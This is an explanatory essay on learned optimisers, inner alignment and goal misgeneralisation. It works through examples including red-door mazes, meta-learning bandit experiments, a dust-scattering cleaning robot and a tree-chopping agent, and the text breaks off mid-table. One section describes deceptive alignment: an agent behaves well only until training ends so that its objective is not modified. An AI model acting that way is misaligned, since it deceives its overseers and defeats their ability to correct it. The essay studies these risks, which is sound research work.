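# How learned optimisers can reach arbitrarily bad outcomes after training

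## Learned optimisers and the claim about their harm

A learned optimiser is a trained AI system that, when it runs, searches among possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. This objective can differ from the one used to train the system. Such a system could perform well throughout training and then, in new conditions, competently pursue a goal its designers never chose. The strongest form of the concern is that the results could be "arbitrarily bad", a phrase that can mean several different things.

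*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced most of the vocabulary for learned optimisers. It calls them "mesa-optimizers", using the Greek prefix "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", because they sit one level below the process that made them.

### Training, weights and policies

A programmer would not get far by writing rules to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses this task to explain how a program can be trained instead. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the program has to turn them into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. The engineer starts with a formula containing many adjustable parameters, applies it to labelled photographs, and uses a loss function to measure how wrong the answers are.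 Training means adjusting the parameters until the loss is low.

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units. Its parameters are called weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one unit influences the next. Engineers usually adjust the weights by gradient descent, which calculates the small change to each weight that would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. The engineer supplies the loss and the examples, but nobody specifies how the finished network should, for example, recognise a cat. Finding out what the resulting weights compute requires investigation after training.

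Hanada keeps some photographs back for testing, because a network might memorise the ones it trained on. This is a good check of how the network handles new photographs of the same sort, but a poor check of how it handles other sorts. Distribution shift is a change in the situations a system meets, compared with those in its training. Mathematical guarantees about performance on new data often assume that no such shift occurs. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Evan Hubinger called that assumption quite questionable, since something in the world is always changing, even if it is only the date.

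Systems that act, such as a program that plays a game or steers a robot, often learn by reinforcement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as giving positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. Developers also use it to refine large language models. The feedback shapes the system's policy, the rule that picks an action for each situation. Loss and reward are both objectives, which are functions that assign scores so that some process can search for better scores. Runtime is the period after training when people use the system, normally with its weights fixed.

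### Two levels of optimisation

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an "optimiser" only if it searches internally, guided by an objective explicitly represented within it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser in this sense, because it keeps water in the bottle only as a result of a person's search through possible designs. Image classifiers are generally not optimisers either, even though gradient descent optimised them. Other researchers dispute whether the danger depends on internal search of this kind.

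Gradient descent qualifies as an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. So does a planning program that predicts the results of many plans and picks the best. Now suppose that gradient descent arrives at a network that runs a planning procedure of its own. There are then two optimisers. The base optimiser is the training process, which selects weights by the base objective. The learned optimiser is the whole trained network, which selects actions or plans by a learned objective. Designers write the base objective, but the learned objective is whatever criterion happened to go with good scores in training.

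Hubinger and colleagues put the relation into two lines. Write θ for the weights, π for a policy, B for the base objective, L for the learned objective and E for an average. On the simplifying assumption that the learned optimiser finds the best policy by its own criterion:

θ* = the θ that maximises E[B(π(θ))]

π(θ) = the π that maximises E[L(π | θ)]

The upper line describes training, and the lower line, the only one that contains L, describes how the network chooses its policy. The base optimiser scores only the resulting policy, so two learned objectives that lead to the same policy in training get the same score, even if one of them might look odd to someone who could read it from the weights. Once the weights are fixed, B is no longer used, and L determines what the system does.

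The designers' intended goal is distinct from both objectives. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of autonomous driving, where the true objective is to drive safely and comfortably, but nobody knows how to express that fully as a loss function. Designers would have to settle for things they can measure, perhaps collisions and hard braking. A network trained on those measures might acquire a third objective, such as matching the speed of the surrounding traffic.

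Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the intended goal and the base objective, and inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the learned objective. A designer who solved only inner alignment would get a system that pursues the base objective even where it differs from the intended goal. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two levels of optimisation to human evolution, but warn that the analogy does not hold up under close scrutiny.

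### The maze with red doors

Two objectives can agree throughout training and diverge afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example in which designers train an agent to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes is red, so the objective "reach something red" gives the same score as "reach a door" in every episode, and further training in these mazes cannot distinguish between them. If the agent is later put in a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, the two objectives no longer give the same scores.

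| Setting | What the agent reaches | Score for "reach a door" | Score for "reach something red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training maze | The red door | 1 | 1 |
| Training maze | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| New maze | The blue door | 1 | 0 |
| New maze | A red object | 0 | 1 |

An agent that reliably reaches the blue door is robustly aligned, meaning its learned objective agrees with the base objective even when conditions change. An agent that reliably navigates to the red objects is pseudo-aligned, meaning the two objectives agreed on the training data but differ elsewhere. An agent might also get lost and reach neither.

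Hubinger gave a similar example on AXRP, in which a green arrow marks the end of every small training maze but appears in the middle of a larger one. An agent might fail because it can't solve larger mazes, but it might also solve them and go to the arrow instead of the end. In the second case it has kept its ability but pursues the wrong objective, a failure that later researchers named goal misgeneralisation. Researchers have since started to measure it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents through more than 100 pipelines and tested each agent in over 250 new environments, to predict from the training how an agent would behave outside it.

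A designer who noticed the coincidence could remove this ambiguity by painting some of the doors blue, but there may be many other ambiguities, and someone would have to notice each one. Accurate labels do not solve the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a system trained on labels that are always correct. "Predict the correct label" and "predict the label the human engineer would give" are both optimal in training, but they later give different answers on adversarial code.

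Sometimes the training data contain enough information to identify the rewarded objective, but training still doesn't select for it. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else lights it. An observer could work out that the reward depends on the lamp, because it arrives when the lamp lights and not when the button is pressed. But an agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises lamplight both press the button as often as they can. The base optimiser selects agents by their behaviour, so it doesn't favour either one.

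Hubinger and colleagues conclude from cases like these that when the training data don't determine the objective, there are many more ways to be pseudo-aligned than robustly aligned, because every other objective that fits the data is a way to be pseudo-aligned. This counting argument is weaker than it may look, because it gives the number of candidates but not the chance that training produces any one of them. That chance depends on the training method's inductive biases, such as a bias towards simpler solutions. Hubinger made the same point on AXRP, saying that when systems behave identically in training, inductive biases determine which one training produces.

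The pseudo-aligned agent in the maze also does no real harm. It forfeits one point, and its designers can see it standing next to a red object.

### Five premises

Hubinger and colleagues warned that unintended optimisation could be dangerous if it leads a system to take "extremal actions outside the scope of its intended behavior" in trying to maximise its learned objective. They were most concerned about systems whose objectives and search procedures both carry over to the real world. They wrote that the machine learning systems of 2019 certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers (their term for learned optimisers), and that it was unknown whether future systems might. They described their own work as "still only speculative".

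A warning about extreme actions is some way short of an argument that outcomes can be arbitrarily bad. Laid out in full, that argument needs five premises:

1. Training yields an optimiser.
2. The optimiser's learned objective differs from the intended goal.
3. The optimiser keeps improving its behaviour at runtime.
4. It can change its environment.
5. The extremes it reaches are bad without limit.

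Why would training yield an optimiser at all, when nobody asked for one? Hubinger and colleagues give a reason of economy, with a small model. Imagine an environment made up of N kinds of situation, each of which calls for a completely different policy. The base optimiser has a budget of P bits, where one bit of optimisation cuts the remaining candidates in half. It can spend the budget on tuning the network's fixed responses, but then it has to spread the spending over all N situations. Or it can spend f(x) bits on producing a network that applies x bits of search by itself at runtime, all of it to the situation at hand. The optimisation that reaches each situation is then

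(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model supposes that training picks the x that makes this largest. Say, to have a number, that each bit of runtime search costs 50 bits of the training budget. With 10 kinds of situation, one more bit of search takes 5 bits of tuning away from each of them, which is a bad bargain. With 1,000 kinds it takes away 0.05. So the more varied the task, the greater the pull towards a network that searches. Tic-tac-toe, which simple rules solve perfectly, exerts no such pull.

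Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. Its result depends heavily on the assumption that situations don't overlap. Real situations do, and a habit tuned for one often works in the next, so fixed responses should cover more situations than the formula allows. The model also assumes that small steps of gradient descent, each improving the score, can lead to a network that searches. They list this as a separate condition that may fail.

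*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) offers some more recent support for the premise about objectives. It argues that a trained model almost surely falls short of its training objective, however well the designers specified it, in part because limited computing power leaves the optimisation unfinished. This is a good reason to expect errors, but the paper's examples are misclassified images and suboptimal actions, and a classifier that mislabels a few images is not necessarily pursuing some other goal. The premise requires a system that departs from the intended goal consistently in one direction, and the ambiguity in the red-door maze is better evidence for that than the existence of errors.

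Unlike the maze agent, an alarming agent would improve at runtime and have influence over its environment. The maze agent goes to a red object that is already there. An agent that kept finding better ways to reach red things, and could also make more of them, would move further and further from any behaviour its designers had watched in training. That behaviour would not necessarily be harmful, so the argument also needs a premise about how bad the extremes are.

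The conclusion requires all five premises. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give all five together a probability of about one in three. The wider danger could be more likely than this, because a system that follows fixed habits and does no internal search might also do great damage.

### Three readings of "arbitrarily bad"

On the score-gap reading of "arbitrarily bad", a system's performance on the base objective can fall short by any amount. High scores in training do not limit how far its score can fall below the best one available when conditions change. This is hard to deny as a claim about evidence, but as a literal claim about size it requires a base objective with an unlimited scale. Scores in the red-door maze run from 0 to 1, so the shortfall can never exceed one point per maze. A low score is also not necessarily harmful,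 because the base objective is only a stand-in for what people care about. An agent that never leaves its starting square scores 0 for reaching a door, as does the agent that heads for the red object, and neither has hurt anyone.

On the no-floor reading, true value has no lower bound, so for any outcome, a worse one is possible. This is primarily a claim about ethics rather than machine learning. Defending "arbitrarily bad" in this sense requires showing both that value has no lower bound and that a learned optimiser could bring about worse and worse outcomes without limit. If the system can bring about only a finite number of outcomes, one of them is the worst, and the harm can be no greater than that, even if worse outcomes are possible in theory.

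The catastrophe reading is a weaker claim, in which the harm is finite but so great that people cannot recover from it. On AXRP, Hubinger described the real problem as models taking actions "so bad that they're unrecoverable". Designers can ordinarily notice a fault, shut the system down and train a new one, but he fears a mistake that these steps cannot repair. Bengio and colleagues use a related idea, loss of control, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas.

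Some of the three can be true while others are false. A score gap can be arbitrarily large without any harm resulting. An outcome only has to be bad enough to count as a catastrophe, which is possible even if there is a limit to how bad outcomes can be.

In the 2019 text, the claim is about a gap in scores. Hubinger and colleagues write that, with enough training, a mesa-optimizer should come to score highly on the base objective in training conditions, but that outside them "the difference could be arbitrarily large". They add that this can also happen in training conditions early on, before the system has learned much. They don't say which two quantities differ, but the sentence is about scores on the base objective, and the surrounding text doesn't discuss how good or bad the outcomes are for people.

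The catastrophe reading appears later in the same paper, in the discussion of deceptive alignment, where a learned optimiser behaves well in training because it would otherwise be modified. Hubinger and colleagues borrow a scenario from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In it, failures of single systems that run large-scale infrastructure may be catastrophic but are probably still recoverable. As people rely on more automated systems, a simultaneous failure of many of them eventually becomes impossible to recover from. This reading requires only that the extreme outcomes be irreversible. The no-floor reading of the fifth premise requires an argument that true value has no lower bound, which the paper does not give.

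## How a trained system keeps improving its behaviour

The third premise of the argument is that a learned optimiser keeps improving its behaviour at runtime. It can do this even if the weights that training improved stay fixed, because the weights only determine how the system responds to its inputs and its own earlier calculations, and those keep changing while it runs.

Planning is the simplest case. Suppose a program draws plans at random, scores them by its learned objective and carries out the best one. If the scores range evenly from 0 to 1, the best of n plans has an expected score of n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one plan, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. The program does better by its objective just by running longer. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the best chess and Go programs of 2019 already searched at runtime, though programmers had written the search and training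 supplied only the rules of thumb that guided it. Researchers disagree about whether training produces planners without that help.

A planner also has to predict where each plan would lead, so its choices improve as its predictions do. A delivery robot that finds a corridor blocked can plan around it on the next trip, with the same goal and the same weights, as long as it can store that fact. A neural network can store it in its activations, the numbers its units compute from an input, if it carries some of them over from one step to the next. The fact can also stay in the network's context, the text or other record it receives as input.

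### A worked example with two levers

A player can pull either of two levers. One pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but the player doesn't know which is which. Researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine.

The first pull is a guess, with an expected payout of 0.5. If it pays, the chance that this is the good lever rises to 0.9, so the player should pull it again. If it doesn't, the other lever has a 0.9 chance of being the good one, so the player should switch. Either way, the second pull has an expected payout of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

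The third pull is no better on average than the second. If the first two results agree, the player is almost certain which lever is good, but if they conflict, the player is back at even odds. The expected payout averaged over both cases is again 0.82. After three results there can't be a tie. The majority points to the good lever with probability 0.972, so the fourth pull has an expected payout of about 0.88.

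| Pull | Results seen so far | Chance of choosing the good lever | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.878 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.991 | 0.893 |

The player follows the same policy throughout, using a counter that starts at zero. The player adds one whenever the left lever pays or the right lever fails, and subtracts one whenever the left lever fails or the right lever pays. If the counter is above zero, the player pulls the left lever; if it is below zero, the right lever; and at zero, either one. The improvement comes entirely from changes in the counter, and the expected payout can never exceed 0.9 because neither lever pays more often than that.

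### Networks that learn with frozen weights

Training can produce a policy like this without anyone writing the rule. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) wanted reinforcement learning that needed less experience to master a task. They trained a recurrent network, which carries a set of activations called its hidden state from one step to the next. At each step the network received its latest action and reward along with the new observation. They kept the hidden state through several episodes of the same task and reset it when a new task began. Training adjusted the weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes of a task.

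*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the weight updates in this method slow learning and the changes in the hidden state fast adaptation. Training on the total reward across episodes favours networks that explore, even though nobody programs them to, because finding out early how a task works brings more reward in the later episodes.

On new bandit problems with ten levers and 100 pulls, the trained network earned 83.5 on average, against 49.9 for random pulls and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method mathematicians designed for bandits. With fifty levers and 500 pulls, the network fell behind, earning 438.9 to the Gittins index's 463.7. A network of the same design closed that gap when Duan and colleagues trained it to copy the Gittins index's choices, so the shortfall came from the training method, not from a limit on what such a network can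 compute.

They also trained a network to find a target in small mazes. In an unfamiliar maze, its successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so it was making some use of what it had already seen, though it occasionally lost track of the target and explored again. The next three episodes took 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 steps, showing no further improvement. Training had allowed only two episodes per maze, so it had never rewarded improvement after the second.

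In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) tested whether a network could keep improving without changes to its weights. They trained a small recurrent network on 20,000 two-lever problems of 100 pulls each, then fixed its weights and gave it 300 new problems. When the two levers' odds of reward were independent, the network lost less reward than two standard methods, but more than the Gittins index. When they withheld the reward from the network's inputs, it did no better than chance.

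One of their tasks used the pair of levers above, with odds of 0.9 and 0.1 in random order. Networks trained on linked levers like these, where the odds of one reveal the odds of the other, beat networks trained on independent levers when the test levers were linked. They did worse when the test levers were independent, because they had learned a way of learning that relied on the link.

The learned procedure can give up immediate reward to get information. In another experiment, the network had eleven levers and five pulls. One lever paid 5, nine paid 1, and the eleventh paid at most 1, but the exact amount identified the lever that paid 5. On the first pull, a random choice among the other ten levers paid 1.4 on average, while the informative lever paid 0.55. The trained network pulled the informative lever once and then the best lever four times, for an average total of 20.55.

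Wang and colleagues tested their trained network on a task that neuroscientists use to tell planning from habit. The task has two rooms, one much more likely to give a reward, and two actions, each of which usually leads to one room but sometimes to the other. Suppose an action leads to the room it rarely reaches, and there is a reward there. A learner acting from habit would tend to repeat that action because a reward followed it, while one that plans would tend to switch to the action that usually leads to that room. The trained network switched, even though the algorithm that trained it builds no model of the task. Wang and colleagues warn that this pattern has other possible explanations. For example, a rule much like the lever counter would produce it too, by keeping count of which room gives rewards and always taking the action that usually leads there.

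In their most demanding task, the network saw two images, one of which brought a reward throughout the episode. Its first choice was a guess, but from the second trial on it picked the rewarded image every time, even with images that had never appeared in training. Only 43% of training runs reached that level, even with the best settings.

Two years later, *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) proposed that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex to learn in much this way. In the paper's simulations, the training algorithm had a learning rate of 0.00005. With its weights fixed, the network adjusted to new results at a rate orders of magnitude higher, and it adjusted faster when the levers' odds were changing quickly. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because one applies to weights and the other to estimates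 of a lever's reward. Still, the network took thousands of episodes to train but could respond to a change in the odds within a few pulls.

### Learning from examples in the context

Most language models are transformers, networks that use an operation called self-attention to combine information from different parts of a sequence of items called tokens. A transformer can often learn a new task from a few examples in its context, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) offers one explanation, that the transformer runs gradient descent on the examples.

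Their basic case is a linear rule. The context holds N pairs of numbers or lists of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), all of which fit y = Wx for some W that differs from problem to problem, and the network has to predict y for a new x. Someone who solved this by gradient descent would start from W = 0 and try to reduce the squared error

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

One step with learning rate η gives W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ, so the prediction for the new x is

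(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Each example contributes its yᵢ in proportion to how well its xᵢ matches the new x. Self-attention similarly compares the current token with the others and adds up their contents, weighted by how well they match. A single layer of a simplified, linear form of self-attention can compute the sum of the examples' contributions exactly.

If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and η/N is 0.2, which suits these values of x, the prediction for x = 3 is 0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6. This matches the rule y = 2x. With the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same calculation gives 9, which matches y = 3x, so the examples determine which rule the calculation applies.

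A layer that can do this won't necessarily learn to do it in training. But when von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear layer on random problems with ten inputs and ten examples each, its loss matched that of one step of gradient descent and its predictions were almost the same, even for inputs on a different scale from those in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gave a theoretical reason for this by showing that a single layer of this type reaches its lowest possible training loss on linear problems when it carries out one step of gradient descent.

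Von Oswald and colleagues conclude that trained transformers become mesa-optimisers, though they expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Even in the linear case, "optimiser" overstates what a self-attention layer does, because a single step of gradient descent computes one fixed sum without comparing alternatives. Deeper versions take several steps and improve on plain gradient descent, but they optimise the fit to the examples in the prompt, and it is hard to see how that could lead to a catastrophe.

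### Learning, or responding to observations

Some people who worry about learned optimisers took the 2018 results as evidence that training readily produces them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that basic theory would predict the results. A network facing an unfamiliar bandit has to use the results of its pulls to choose the next one, just as a network playing Pong has to use the ball's position to move its paddle, and nobody would say the Pong player had acquired a new learning algorithm. Shah accepted that one could describe the bandit player as running a learning algorithm, but denied that this was surprising or any real evidence of search inside the network.

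The lever counter supports his view, because it is both a fixed response to a history of observations and the best possible way of learning which lever pays. Nothing about the levers determines which description to use. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* treats the split between inner and outer learning in Duan and colleagues' method as theoretical, since the whole system is a single network.

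Abram Demski, another researcher in the field, replied that learning a task and learning how to learn lie on a spectrum, with no sharp line between them. In his example, if rain always lasts two days, a system that forecasts a second rainy day has only learned a fact about rain. If the patterns of rain keep changing, a good forecaster has to work out the current pattern from recent days, and the wider the range of patterns, the more its method resembles general-purpose learning.

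Demski cared about the spectrum because of its implications for control. A system at the low end recognises which of its familiar tasks it is facing, so the training data largely determine what it does. The training data constrain a system at the high end less, because it works things out as it goes, and this gives it more room to pursue the wrong goal competently. He conceded that the bandit experiments were only slight evidence, but he expected more capable systems to keep moving up the spectrum.

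Shah seems right to place the experiments near the low end. The maze network improved for as many episodes as training had rewarded and then stopped, and the networks trained on linked levers did worse once the link was gone. For the argument about harm, though, it is much more useful to ask, as Demski does, how far a system's behaviour can move from what training has already tested than to ask whether the word "learning" applies.

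### Why training might favour optimisation at runtime

The lever example suggests one reason for training to produce systems that adapt. Which lever gives the reward isn't decided until the game begins, so training can't build the answer into the weights. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that a learned optimiser can adjust to a new situation immediately, whereas the base optimiser can only modify the system afterwards.

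Their other reason is economy. In their toy model, with a training budget of P bits, N kinds of situation and a cost of f(x) bits for x bits of search, training arrives at

x* = the x that maximises (P − f(x))/N + x

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify f. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) = x², so that each further bit of search uses more of P than the last. Raising x slightly adds search at a rate of 1 and removes tuning at a rate of 2x/N. The two rates are equal at x* = N/2.

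| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits of search (x*) | Training bits spent on search | Tuning bits per situation | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 625 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 20 |

With two kinds of situation, search adds only half a bit to 500, which a real training run might easily miss. With fifty, search supplies more than three-quarters of the total. The size of the budget doesn't affect x* until there are more than 63 kinds of situation. Beyond that, N/2 bits of search would take more than the 1,000 bits available, so x can't rise above about 31.6.

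The model assumes that situations don't overlap, that gradient descent can reach a network that searches, and that a bit of tuning is worth the same as a bit of search. It also assumes that building a search procedure takes the same amount of optimisation in every environment, because search is a general method that works in much the same way everywhere. Hubinger and colleagues admit that this is only roughly true. They also admit that N is vague, since an environment with the same broad features every time but random details is one situation at one level of description and a great many at another. The trained system's computing power also limits x.

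Simplicity, like variety, could favour search. If a maze is long enough, a list of every turn takes up more space than a general procedure for solving mazes. A base optimiser biased towards short descriptions might therefore produce the general procedure, even if it trained only on that one maze. A penalty on computing time at runtime would instead favour ready-made responses. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that developers used vastly more computation to train most models than to run them, which also seemed to favour fixed responses over search.

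### When improvement makes behaviour worse

The networks in these experiments got better at what their designers wanted. But a system with a different objective could behave well only because it was bad at pursuing that objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call suboptimality alignment. If such a system got better at pursuing its objective, its behaviour could get worse.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose learned objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans to pursue its own objective and gets a good score from the base optimiser. At runtime, it improves its model of the world and correctly predicts that cleaning only moves dirt from the floor to the bag. Since this doesn't reduce the total amount of stuff, the robot stops cleaning.

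In the maze with red doors, the wrong objective showed only after the surroundings changed. Here the room, the dirt and the objective stay the same, and only the robot's predictions change, by becoming more accurate. An engineer could test the robot in the room where it was going to work and still miss the problem, and fixing the robot's mistakes would make the problem worse.

The example depends on a coincidence, because the false belief has to cancel out the bad objective and also survive training. The outcome after training depends on what the robot can do. If it only has a vacuum cleaner, it can't reduce the amount of matter in the world, and the owner is left with a dirty floor.

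Hubinger and colleagues' other example, which they suggest is perhaps more realistic, requires no false belief. In it, a simple strategy serves both the learned and base objectives, while a complicated one scores higher by the learned objective but badly by the base objective. The system behaves well while it has found only the simple strategy, but switches to the complicated one if it runs for long enough to find it.

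The longer a system searches, the more likely it is to find a harmful plan. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is of the complicated, harmful kind, and the system draws plans at random. Its chance of finding a harmful one is about 0.1% if it looks at ten plans before acting, and about 63% if it looks at 10,000. Over thousands of short training episodes, the harmful plan would probably turn up a few times, and the base optimiser would penalise it. But if the plan takes more steps to work out than any training episode allows, it can't turn up in training, however many episodes there are. The base optimiser then has no chance to penalise it before the system's first long run at runtime.

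A better model of the world might also include the training process, which is how deceptive alignment could arise. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts in the bottom left corner of a 3 × 3 grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible, while the agent's learned objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and the base optimiser can modify the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, the base optimiser changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three. An agent that plans ahead therefore pursues the base objective until training ends. To do this, the agent needs an objective that extends beyond the next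 modification, a model of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will pass. The example assumes that the agent has all of these, whereas a real system would have to acquire them.

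## How it changes its environment

The argument's fourth premise is that a learned optimiser can change its environment. Nearly every system that acts can do this to some extent, so the premise is easy to grant. The premise matters because these changes affect what the system encounters next.

Researchers in reinforcement learning describe a system's interaction with its environment as a loop. The system picks an action, which helps determine the environment's next state, and then picks again from the actions available in that state. Some actions, such as unlocking a door, open up possibilities, while others, such as rolling off a ledge, permanently close them off.

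An image classifier's outputs normally don't affect its later inputs. If it labels a cat as a dog, it still receives the same next photograph. A classifier with an error rate of 1% makes about ten mistakes in 1,000 photographs, and the earlier mistakes don't make the later ones worse. Suppose an agent crossing a large building has a 1% chance, at each step, of taking a wrong turn that it doesn't know how to undo. Its chance of still being on the right route is about 37% after 100 steps and 5% after 300. After a wrong turn, it acts in places that its training may never have covered.

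A learned optimiser can choose an action because of the state it leads to, and that state may be one its designers never thought of.

### The robot that scatters dust

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose learned objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping makes floors clean, so the robot scores well in training. At runtime it finds a way to make a clean floor dusty, such as scattering the dust it has just swept up, so that it can sweep the floor again.

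Suppose there are ten dusty floors, and that sweeping or scattering takes one minute.

| Plan | Minutes | Score by the learned objective | Dusty floors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep each floor once, then stop | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Alternate sweeping and scattering on one floor | 480 | 240 | 10 |
| Sweep all ten floors, then alternate scattering and sweeping on one | 480 | 245 | 0 |

The designers want the first plan. Alternating for an eight-hour day scores 24 times as much but leaves the building as dusty as it was that morning. The third plan scores five points more than alternating because it also sweeps the other nine floors, and it happens to end on a sweep, which leaves every floor clean. The learned objective gives no weight to the final state of the floors, so the owner might come back to ten dusty floors or to none, depending on which plan the robot finds.

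Short training episodes could hide this behaviour. In ten minutes the robot can do no better than sweep the ten floors once, because it can't sweep while it scatters dust. Scattering gains it nothing until the twelfth minute. Until it has swept all ten floors, the same actions serve both its objective and the designers' goal. A robot trained only in ten-minute episodes might therefore have been able to scatter dust all along but never had a reason to.

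This is an example of divergence, but it is far from catastrophic. The robot's score rises by a point every two minutes for as long as it runs, but the damage is limited to ten dusty floors and some wasted electricity. So harm can be limited even when the objective has no upper limit. For the harm to keep growing with the score, the robot would have to use up something people need or get hold of more floors.

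### An agent that runs out of trees

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an experiment in which an agent did use up something it needed. The agent moved around a simulated 10 × 10 grid that started with ten trees, and it earned one point for each tree it chopped down. New trees grew faster when more were standing. With n trees standing, and n below ten, the chance of a new one appearing at each step was

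0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)

subject to a minimum of one in a million.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.224 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

Regrowth slows only moderately until the last tree falls, and then almost stops. The best policy is to chop sustainably, taking fewer trees when they are scarce.

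At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grid usually stayed full. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose and the trees became sparser, but it kept chopping even when only one to three were left. It ran in 256 copies of the grid at once, and in most of them it cut down every tree. It then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the forest recovered. Eventually it chopped freely only when at least seven trees were standing, which usually kept between six and nine on the grid. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero instead, the agent still cut down every tree, and none grew back.

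The agent learned continually in a world that never reset, so the experiment had no separate phase after training, and Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent had experienced so far as its training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show a finished system going wrong after training. The agent eventually recovered through further training. If the designers had fixed its weights when the reward peaked, the same policy would have faced the bare grid with no gradient descent to correct it.

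Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation. Until the trees ran short, better chopping had always brought more reward, so "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both fitted the agent's experience. But the agent had never encountered a shortage, and it may not have learned how slowly an empty grid regrows. The results don't distinguish a wrong goal from missing knowledge, or show that this small network searched through plans. They do show that the damage came from the agent's competence, because it had not depleted the trees while it was acting at random.

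Another of their experiments did separate training from testing. Its agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It trained in games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In test games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples. The agent had created these unfamiliar conditions itself by succeeding, much as the robot does when it runs out of dusty floors. An agent trained in games of 100 steps didn't have this problem.

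### Changing the data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. Such a change can be good, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

Systems that only make predictions can also change their environment if people act on the predictions. In a case that Krueger and colleagues discuss, a model predicted that asthma patients were at low risk from pneumonia. Their risk was low because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If doctors then relied on the model and treated them less aggressively, the patients would do worse and the prediction would become false. A classifier's error can therefore extend beyond a single output when people use that output in a way that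 affects later cases.

Krueger and colleagues were mostly interested in systems that score better by causing such a shift. A program that recommends news articles can predict clicks more accurately by understanding its users better, but also by driving away users who are hard to predict or by narrowing users' interests. All three raise its measured accuracy, but the designers want only the first.

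An incentive can be present without having any effect. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause a shift present if doing so would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience. For example, a recommender that learns only from the current click, and never from how its choices affect later users, may have no way of discovering that driving some users away would improve its performance. The danger is that a change to the training method reveals an incentive nobody knew about.

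Krueger and colleagues tested this with two simple problems. In one, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Predicting zero for both gave the smallest expected error in the current round. But whenever the second prediction was above 0.5, the first number was always zero in the next round. Moving the second prediction from 0 to just over 0.5 therefore added about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but made the next round easier. They wanted the program to ignore this opportunity.

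In the other problem, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
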